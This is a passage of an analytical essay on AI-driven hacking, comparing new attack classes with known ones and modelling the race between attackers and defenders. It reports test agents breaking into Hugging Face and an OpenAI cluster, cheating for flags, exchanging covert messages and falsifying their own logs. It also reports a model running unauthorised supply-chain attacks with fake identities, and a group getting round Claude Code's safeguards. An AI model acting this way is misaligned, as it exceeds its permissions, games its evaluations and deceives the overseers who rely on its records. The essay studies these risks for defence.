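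In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. The test, ExploitGym, requires an agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards for the test and meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other.

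According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. They also gained administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on July 20, a week after the main phase had ended.

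The agents were trying to get a passing score. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Many agents already had the right flag through cheating, but believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how agents obtained their flags, so they gained nothing from the attack.

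Some agents also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions. METR found small alterations in about 7% of the records it examined. Falsified records undermine any monitoring that relies on an agent's log being accurate.

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, focused on July 7 to 13, and relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact their report, but the investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. The main facts seem reliable because OpenAI and Hugging Face confirm them, but the agents' motives are less certain.

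The agents used several zero-days, so they found flaws that the makers had missed. But the flaws OpenAI lists belong to familiar kinds, such as server-side request forgery and template injection, and the agents also used login credentials that people had accidentally made public. Even the hidden messages, which nobody at OpenAI had planned for, used a covert channel of the kind Lampson described in 1973. By the broken-assumption test, the incident produced new instances and perhaps some new techniques, but no new class of attack.

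### How far the analogy goes

The case for taking these examples seriously is that very simple searches exceeded their designers' expectations in every medium where people tried them. The radio is the strongest example because it used a physical channel that the experimenters had not considered. Hide-and-seek shows that a system can keep surprising its designers long after they think they have seen everything. Recent agents also have a general knowledge of computers and can look for flaws in systems that are new to them. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one investigator calls the incident "a major warning shot" and fears that it may be the last.

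A sceptic can answer that the early searches had advantages an attacker usually lacks. The first is a huge number of attempts without penalty. An attacker sending a real server one request a second would need 12 years to make 380 million attempts.

The second is a score that rewards partial progress. Layzell's search failed when he rewarded only real oscillation, since ten randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate, and succeeded only after he rewarded any strong signal. A well-built lock doesn't reveal that a key is nearly correct, but a side channel often does, as in the letter-by-letter password check. A search that can measure time may therefore be able to improve its guesses gradually where the designer saw no way to do so.

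The third advantage is that nobody had designed the hide-and-seek simulator or the Q*bert cartridge to resist an opponent, so their bugs are weak evidence of what an agent could find in a controller with a few hundred checked lines of code. Selection also makes the record look more impressive, because Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising stories, which left out experiments that went as planned.

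The sceptic's points weaken the early cases more than the recent ones. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no simulator to rehearse in, and their targets were professionally maintained systems. But they did have a lot of computing power. Tens of thousands of agents were launched, and the most active ones reasoned at enormous length.

### What would count as evidence

Evidence about superhuman hacking would have to come from a target that skilled people had long failed to break and whose designers had published their threat model. The agents would get a limited number of attempts and no score for partial progress. A success would count only if it used an attacker ability missing from the threat model and outside specialists found no earlier description of the attack. No published experiment seems to meet all these conditions.

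Researchers could run an easier version with an attack class they already know. They could train a model only on text written before 2014, give it a computer with vulnerable memory chips, and ask it to change data it has no permission to write. If it came up with Rowhammer, it would have found a class that was new to it. This resembles Kettle's test with his unpublished technique, but it would use a whole class and real hardware. The hard part would be making sure the training data contained no later text.

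Repeating the experiment with increasingly capable models would test the premise that a more capable searcher breaks more assumptions. If the stronger models succeeded in fewer attempts, that would support the premise, but failure by all of them would be weaker evidence, as with Fogh's failed attempt at Meltdown. Researchers would also need to run the experiment with the model on a separate machine that could only send messages, since the physical rejoinder covers that case.

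## Does the AI threat come from new attack classes or from known ones at scale?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 used familiar kinds of flaw. Some security researchers conclude that new attack classes are irrelevant to the threat. An AI system that only repeated known attacks could do enormous harm if it did so cheaply and against everyone at once, using stolen passwords, unpatched software and convincing phone calls to staff. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, take this view of the company's model in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. The model relied on well-understood techniques, but they found little comfort in that because most human attackers rely on them too.

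### How attackers get in

The 2026 edition of the yearly data breach study by Verizon, an American telephone company, covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. According to Security Point Break (2026), attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 31% of cases, up from 20% a year earlier, making this the most common method for the first time in the study's history. Stolen credentials (mostly passwords) fell to 13%, partly because Verizon began to separately count *pretexting*, in which an attacker deceives someone with an invented story. The 13% covers only the first step of a break-in, and attackers used stolen credentials at some stage in 39% of breaches, according to Passwork, a company that sells password software.

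Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, works from a different set of cases. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives these figures for the attacks of 2025 whose starting point its investigators could identify:

| First way in | Share |
|---|---|
| Exploited vulnerability | 32% |
| Deceptive phone call | 11% |
| Another attacker's earlier break-in | 10% |
| Stolen credentials | 9% |
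| Compromised website | 8% |
| Deceptive email | 6% |
| Insider | 6% |
| Compromised supplier | 5% |
| Other | 13% |

Exploited vulnerabilities rarely belong to a new class. The three that Mandiant saw most often were zero-days in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. The SAP program let people upload files without logging in, and the Oracle one failed to check who was making a request. The Microsoft flaw was unsafe deserialisation, a class that dates from 2009. At least four groups probably exploited the SAP flaw before the company released a fix, and six more did so afterwards.

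The US agency CISA keeps a public list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports Verizon's finding that organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the listed flaws. OffSeq's *Verizon DBIR 2026* puts the median time to a complete fix at 43 days. CISA adds a flaw only if it has a CVE number and a known remedy, so an attack through a channel nobody had recognised could not appear on the list.

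Like Maddie Stone's review of the zero-days of 2021, these figures show that most attackers don't need new attack classes, but they don't show that attackers have none. Mandiant's percentages leave out break-ins whose starting point it couldn't identify, and those are the most likely to have used an unfamiliar method. Attackers also have no reason to use a rare method on a company that hasn't installed last month's security update.

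The figures are even weaker evidence about AI, because both sets of cases end in 2025. Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026), Verizon's researchers mainly blame slow patching for the rise in exploitation, but they expect new models to make it worse.

### What Mythos Preview found

Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a program and its source code in an isolated container, and asked it in a short paragraph to find a vulnerability. They had each copy of the model focus on a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. A final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000.

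Mythos Preview was much better than Anthropic's earlier model, Opus 4.6, at turning flaws into attacks. Given a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. The test left out Firefox's *sandbox*, the barrier that confines an attacker who has taken over a web page, so these were not complete attacks on a user's computer.

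Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May 22, 2026, the company had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical. Reviewers, most of them from six outside firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and that 1,094 (62.4%) deserved a high or critical rating. At that rate, the 6,202 would include nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws. About 50 partner organisations had also found more than 10,000 high or critical flaws in their own software.

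Mythos Preview seems to overrate severity more than Anthropic first thought. In April, reviewers agreed exactly with its ratings in 89% of 198 reports. In a larger check in May, only 69% of the real flaws kept their high or critical rating (1,094 of 1,587). In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Bruce Schneier objects that Anthropic withholds the details, finds something "fishy" in the data, and denies that the model finds vulnerabilities better than other models do. Mozilla's figure of 271 vulnerabilities, found in one version of Firefox while testing the model, is easier to trust because Mozilla's own engineers had to fix them.

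None of the finds that Carlini and colleagues describe is a new class:

| Where the flaw was | Age | Kind of mistake | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD's network code | 27 years | Arithmetic that goes wrong for numbers very far apart | Instance |
| FFmpeg, a video library | 16 years | Write outside reserved memory | Instance |
| FreeBSD's file server | 17 years | Buffer overflow, exploited by return-oriented programming | Instance |
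| A virtual machine monitor in a memory-safe language | Not given | Write outside reserved memory, in an unsafe block | Instance |
| The Linux kernel | Various | Chains of two to four flaws, mostly in memory handling | Instances in new combinations |
| Cryptography libraries | Not given | Oversights in programming known algorithms | Instances |

Anthropic's researchers similarly describe the building blocks of these attacks as well understood, and only the particular flaws and the ways of chaining them as new. In a later post, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that the chaining worried them most. A single flaw in a modern system often lets an attacker do only one forbidden thing, such as read a piece of memory, which may be useless by itself.

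The lack of a new attack class is weak evidence that the model couldn't find one. The researchers looked mainly for memory errors, partly because an existing tool can confirm them automatically, and a search that rewards finding known kinds of mistake will mostly find those. The set-up also didn't reward the model for noticing anything about the chip it ran on. In April, more than 99% of the flaws had no patch and Anthropic was keeping them secret, so outsiders could not classify them.

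Mythos Preview also made old flaws more dangerous. The researchers gave it 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. The researchers describe two of the exploits, which each took a day or less. One cost under $1,000 and the other under $2,000. Both needed a permission that most carefully configured machines don't grant, and in a few cases the model referred to already published exploits. Still, if an attacker can turn a published fix into an attack within a day, an organisation that takes 43 days to install the fix is exposed for about six weeks.

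Carlini and colleagues expect defences that only make an attack tedious to lose much of their value, because a model gets through tedious steps quickly. They think "hard barriers" such as W⊕X will last better. Calling W⊕X a hard barrier seems generous, since return-oriented programming gets round it and their own FreeBSD exploit used that technique. But some layered defences did hold. The model found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger from another computer, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them remotely.

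### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out a whole attack. Its test "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model finished it in 6 of 10.

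Ten runs per version are too few to show that the newer version was better. If the nine successes were assigned at random to the 20 runs, the newer version would get six or more about 18% of the time. However, the newer version also finished 3 of 10 runs on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which the earlier version had failed to complete. Neither network had defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms.

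AISI then spent five months building a harder network called Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The network had strong login controls, protected internal traffic and security software on its machines, and AISI did not plant a way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would break it. In December AISI announced that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken it in all 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

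Zero Energy comes closer than the other evidence to showing AI systems doing original security research. AISI's technical report, quoted in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), describes models that formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier networks. The article credits the models with new techniques, but nobody seems to have claimed a new class of attack.

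The test also made things easier for the models in several ways. AISI had disabled their safeguards, and nobody was watching the network. AISI had also turned off a group of Windows protections, including one for login secrets, because they worked badly in the simulation. A misconfigured router let the models fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network. Researchers had described this kind of forgery in 1985, so the attack wasn't new. But AISI ran the test with this unintended opening even though SpecterOps had helped build the network and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had helped review its design.

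Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

AISI has also tested whether models attack targets without permission. In a *supply-chain attack*, the attacker plants malicious code in software that other people will install. In AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra completed one against an unauthorised target in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

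People had done this before. In 2024 an engineer discovered a back door in XZ Utils, a compression program. The person who planted it had spent about two years winning the maintainer's trust, apparently with the help of fake accounts. The 29.2% therefore measures how often the model chose a known kind of attack, and the model may have behaved differently because it suspected it was in a simulation.

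### AI in real attacks

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group got around the safeguards of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, by posing as a security company doing authorised tests. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work against about 30 organisations, with people making four to six important decisions in each operation. A few of the attacks succeeded. The campaign relied mostly on freely available hacking tools, and the AI sometimes reported having login details that didn't work. Anthropic published few technical details that outsiders could check.

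Booz Allen (2026), a consultancy, saw the campaign as a shift from AI that assists hackers to AI that carries out the operation itself. That describes a change in who does the work and how fast, but the attacks themselves were already known.

In late November 2026, an attack that Engadget describes as AI-powered disrupted the online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions for days. By early December the government had not named the attacker. There seems to be no public report of criminals or spies using an attack class that an AI system found first, though defenders could have missed such an attack.

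### Two different risks

An attacker who wants to harm as many ordinary organisations as possible gains a great deal from scale. If 1% of organisations have left a particular known flaw open, an attacker who tries 500 of them has a 99.3% chance of getting into at least one (1 − 0.99^500). An AI system can try all 500 at once.

Scale helps much less against a single machine. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the machine contains any flaw of a known class. An attacker who sets 500 copies of an AI system to search it still has at most a 1% chance of finding such a flaw, because all the copies are searching the same machine. If no such flaw exists, the attacker needs a new class of attack, stolen access or a person who can be deceived.

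The evidence on breaches comes almost entirely from systems where known methods can succeed. Verizon and Mandiant study organisations that attackers got into, and Mythos Preview searched large programs that probably contained many undiscovered flaws. We can't infer from these results what a strong AI system would do on a machine where every known method fails. We also can't infer it from the absence of new attack classes in real attacks, since an attacker with many easy targets has no reason to look for one.

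A model that is better at finding known flaws is probably better at security research generally, as the experiments AISI saw on Zero Energy suggest, so it may also be better at finding new attack classes. But nobody has measured how well the first ability predicts the second, and tests against strong targets have given conflicting results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could not break into "fully hardened targets", although the same model broke into AISI's hardened network in every run it finished. The two organisations tested different systems, and "hardened" has no agreed meaning. A Windows network with many services has far more places for a mistake than a controller with a few hundred lines of code.

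OpenAI's "Critical" level covers both risks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* explains that a model can reach it either by developing working zero-days across hardened systems or by devising and carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets. A model that found only new instances of known attack classes could qualify by the first route.

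A system that is well defended by ordinary standards may still be vulnerable to known classes of attack. In nearly a dozen cases, Mythos Preview started with an ordinary user's access to a Linux machine and took full control by chaining known kinds of flaw. A Linux computer used to confine an AI system would probably contain similar flaws, and the AI would already be inside it.

The argument that a superhuman hacker would find channels nobody modelled is strongest for the few systems whose builders have removed the known attack classes, such as a small verified kernel on dedicated hardware. Breach statistics include almost no such systems, and a longer list of flaws in browsers and operating systems would not add any.

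## Can defenders with equal AI find new attack classes first?

The builders of a small verified kernel could search it for unmodelled channels with the same AI models an attacker would use, and they could start sooner because they have the system first. How much this helps depends on how many of the attacker's channels they find and how quickly they can close them.

### A simple model of the race

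Suppose a system contains *N* channels that nobody has discovered. An attacker finds each one with probability *a*, and a defender independently finds and fixes each one with probability *d*. The attacker can use a channel if he finds it and the defender hasn't fixed it, which has probability *a*(1 − *d*). The chance that he can use at least one of the *N* channels is therefore 1 − (1 − *a*(1 − *d*))^*N*.

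The table applies this to a system with 20 channels. The other numbers are invented too, since nobody knows the real ones.

| Case | Attacker finds | Defender finds | Defender fixes in time | Chance that a channel is open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong defender | 10% | 90% | Everything found | 18% |
| Strong defender, slow fixes | 10% | 90% | Half of what is found | 68% |
| Equal sides, independent searches | 50% | 50% | Everything found | 99.7% |
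| Equal sides, similar searches | 50% | 50%, including 95% of the attacker's finds | Everything found | 40% |

Equally skilled sides don't have equal chances, because the attacker gets 20 tries and needs only one success. The defender does much better when both sides tend to find the same channels, because it has usually closed whatever the attacker discovers. Slow fixing hurts the defender just as clearly, since a channel it knows about but hasn't closed is as useful to the attacker as an unknown one.

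### When both sides invest more

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask what happens when attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding vulnerabilities. They measure effort so that one unit finds one vulnerability on average. If a system has *N* vulnerabilities, the attacker puts in *A* units of effort and the defenders put in *D*, the attacker can expect to hold *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N* zero-days, as long as neither *A* nor *D* exceeds *N*.

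With ten vulnerabilities, the attacker expects 0.9 zero-days when each side spends one unit, 2.5 when each spends five, 0.9 when each spends nine, and none when each spends ten. Increased spending by both sides helps the attacker at first, because two small searches rarely find the same flaws, but later helps the defenders, because they have found nearly everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to building a wall along a border, where the second half adds far more protection than the first.

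The 20-channel model behaves the same way. If each side has a 1% chance of finding any given channel, the chance that at least one is open is 18%. That rises to 99.7% when each side has a 50% chance, and falls back to 18% at 99%. Equal improvements in both sides' AI could therefore make a system much less safe before making it safer.

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that a vulnerability stops being dangerous as soon as a defender finds it, and that developers add no new ones. They recognise that in the long run defenders would have to find most vulnerabilities faster than developers introduce them.

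The entrepreneur Richard Socher is more optimistic in an undated essay, *AI Safety Paradox*. He assumes that any system has a large but finite number of attack vectors and that the cost of defending against each depends mostly on the price of intelligence. A defender with $10 million can close ten vectors at $1 million each, or 1,000 at $10,000 each. As the price falls towards zero, the defender can afford to close all of them, and it no longer matters that an attacker needs only one. Socher also thinks defenders usually have more money, and that open-source AI helps them because two sides with similar reasoning can predict each other's attacks, which is the overlap effect in the table.

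He says his argument fails if attackers cut their costs while defenders can't, or if the number of attack vectors is infinite. The first condition is a serious problem for hardware. Cheap AI reasoning may reduce the cost of writing a software patch to almost nothing, but it won't replace the memory chips in a data centre. The argument may also fail in practice even if the number of attack vectors is finite, because engineers keep building new kinds of system, which bring new attack vectors, as prompt injection showed.

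*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies Garfinkel and Dafoe's result to organisations with weak security and points out that the result also depends on companies investing in defence. A hospital that buys no security tools doesn't benefit when they get cheaper.

### How often two searchers find the same flaw

The best measurements of how often different groups find the same vulnerability date from 2017, before AI systems did much of the searching. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study by Ablon and Bogart for the think tank RAND, examined zero-days from 2002 to 2016. CyberScoop reported its estimate that outsiders discover about 5.7% of a stockpile within a year, so an attacker with 100 secret vulnerabilities would still have about 94 a year later. After 14 years, the longest period the study could measure, the figure was 40%.

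*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found more overlap among over 2,600 vulnerabilities reported to software makers. Different parties had independently reported the same flaw in 12.7% of cases, with rates of 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the repeat discoveries came within a month of the first report.

RAND's figure describes flaws that somebody was keeping secret, while Herr and colleagues counted flaws that people had reported. Reported flaws may be easier to find, which would raise the rediscovery rate. But the maker usually fixes a reported flaw, which would lower the rate because nobody can rediscover the flaw in the new version. Either figure would give a defender much less overlap than the 95% in the table. RAND's is probably closer to the case of an attacker who keeps his finds secret.

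AI search could raise these rates. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested in 2019 that highly optimised tools might find the same vulnerabilities as each other more often than people do, which would favour defenders. Nobody seems to have published a rediscovery rate for AI systems comparable with the 2017 figures.

Anthropic's public ledger of its models' finds doesn't measure how often a rival would find the same flaws. By November 2, 2026, the company had marked about 1,650 of its 7,349 entries, or 22%, as duplicates. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a duplicate is a flaw that matches another of the company's own finds, so the 22% shows that Anthropic's searches often find the same flaw more than once. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) instead takes the duplicates as a sign that other people are finding and fixing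 the flaws first. That has happened in individual cases. An earlier VulnCheck post describes a flaw that the security company AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it.

### Numbers found and numbers fixed

DARPA ended its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to find and repair software flaws automatically, in August 2025. In the final, the competing systems found 54 flaws the organisers had planted in open-source software and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and produced patches for 11. These are good results, but the organisers could plant only the kinds of flaw they already knew. A contest patch also needs only to pass the contest's tests, whereas a real one has to satisfy the program's maintainers and then reach its users.

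Google's AI agent Big Sleep is the clearest example of a defender winning a race against attackers. In July 2025, Google announced that the agent had found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that only attackers knew about and were about to use. Google's intelligence staff had already seen signs of the attackers' plans, so Big Sleep had a hint about where to look. The flaw was a memory error, one of the oldest classes of flaw.

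There is much more data on Project Glasswing and on Anthropic's own scans of open-source software. Since April 2026, Anthropic has used Glasswing to give selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview for defence. Anthropic's count from May is on Openwall (2026), a site that hosts security mailing lists, and its count from November is in Anthropic (2026).

| Flaws in open-source software | May 22 | November 2 |
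|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the existing backlog, even if Anthropic stopped reporting. Many more flaws may still be unreported. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidates by November, and outside firms had checked 6,376 and confirmed 6,009.

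The backlog probably overstates the number of real flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without an outside check. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, examined 34 of them. He rejected 19 and rated six as low severity. VulnCheck counts only 217 fixes, but its count covers only flaws marked as fixed in the ledger, which doesn't identify a flaw until its period of secrecy ends. This probably explains most of the gap between 217 and 629.

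People are the bottleneck at several stages. In May Anthropic wrote that some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design patches. It said high and critical flaws took two weeks to patch on average, though that average can only include flaws already patched. Companies repairing their own code moved faster because they didn't have to wait for volunteers. Customers of a separate Anthropic tool patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

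A patch then has to reach the vulnerable machines. Many companies run old versions of software that the new patch doesn't fit, so someone has to adapt it for each version. Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes a Red Hat manager who calls this "the real work". His company and IBM had found and fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in Java libraries. An attacker has fewer people to wait for. Mythos Preview took a day or less to turn each of two known Linux flaws into a working exploit.

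None of this shows defenders finding new attack classes. Anthropic's dashboard labels each publicly detailed flaw by type. Most of those on its list of CVE records are memory errors, and the one labelled "other" is a buffer overflow in LibreOffice. Its partners' finds are harder to judge. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that they found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. That figure comes from a survey of some of the partners and counts finds rather than fixes. The closest thing to a new class from a defender's AI search is still Kettle's Shared-Parser Confusion.

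### What each side has

Defenders of a closed product have its source code, design documents and the engineers who built it. This advantage is smaller for open-source software, which anyone can read, and attackers can recover much of a closed program's logic from the finished version. A chipmaker's advantage is larger, because a processor's internal design is very hard to reconstruct from outside. Intel's engineers could have looked up in their own documents how a discarded read affects the cache, whereas outside researchers had to work it out by experiment.

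Some defenders also get the best models first, though not for long. When it launched Glasswing, Anthropic expected similar capabilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would misuse them. In October 2026, it gave more vetted security teams access to its strongest models. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in credits for work that includes securing open-source software. By December, models from another company had broken into AISI's hardened network. A head start of several months is enough to find and patch many bugs, but not to design and sell a new processor.

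The defender's strongest advantage is the power to redesign. Eliminating channels by construction lowers *N*, the number of channels, for both sides. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of finding any given channel. If the defender cuts the number of channels from 20 to two and never searches, the attacker has a 19% chance of finding at least one open channel. If the defender keeps all 20 and has a 90% chance of finding and fixing each one, the attacker's chance is 18%. The defender doesn't need to know which channels the redesign removed.

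Attackers can concentrate on one opening and choose when to use it. They don't have to keep anything running, while a defender who installs a bad patch may shut down a hospital. Attackers also benefit when a maker can't change its hardware after selling it. Processor makers can alter some behaviour through updates, but no update can move the cells of a memory chip further apart. Apple's M1 and M2 chips have no switch that turns off the feature GoFetch exploits, so programmers have to protect each cryptographic program separately.

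The phrase "equal AI" is also misleading when the attacker is the AI system that the defender wants to confine. The operators could have copies of the same model search for escape routes, and the copies might find nearly all the routes that the confined one would. But the operators would depend on the copies to report everything they found. Copies that share the confined system's aims might not, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had already worked on falsifying records of what they did. If the operators instead use a weaker model that they trust more, they lose the overlap in findings that made the search useful.

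### Why protection against a class takes longer

An ordinary bug is in one product, and the product's maker can often fix it by changing a few lines. Defenders who discover a new attack class have to find out which products it affects and invent a general defence, and then many companies have to adopt it. This can take a long time, as it has with SQL injection and Rowhammer.

A new class is also harder to keep secret while people fix it. The finder of a single bug can tell just one company, but chipmakers, operating-system developers and cloud companies all worked on fixes for Spectre and Meltdown for about seven months, and their activity gave the Graz team a hint about the flaw. Keeping a class secret for longer leaves everyone else exposed, as IBM's silence about differential cryptanalysis left the designers of FEAL.

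A second simple model shows how much the delay matters. Suppose both sides are looking for the same class, and each takes *T* years on average to find it, with the same chance of success every month. The defender finds it first half the time. The fix then takes *L* years, and the probability that the attacker doesn't find the class in that time is e^(−*L*/*T*). The defender therefore finishes in time with probability ½ × e^(−*L*/*T*).

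| Time to fix | Each side needs 5 years to find it | Each side needs 6 months to find it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 50% | 46% |
| 1 year | 41% | 7% |
| 5 years | 18% | 0.002% |

If AI makes attackers and defenders both search ten times faster, the defender's chance of finding and fixing a new attack class before an attacker finds it hardly changes when the fix takes two weeks, but falls from 41% to 7% when the fix takes a year. The chance stays the same only if AI speeds up fixing as much as searching, which is plausible for software but much less so for factories and installed hardware.

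The model underestimates how well defenders do when they can use a temporary measure, such as switching off a vulnerable feature. It overestimates how well they do when they have to publish the defence before everyone has installed it, because attackers learn from the announcement what to look for. Much also depends on whether the system's owner can shut it down. Someone who runs a single computer to confine an AI system can switch it off on the day they learn of a new attack class and leave it off until they have a fix, but the people who run hospitals, banks and power grids usually can't.
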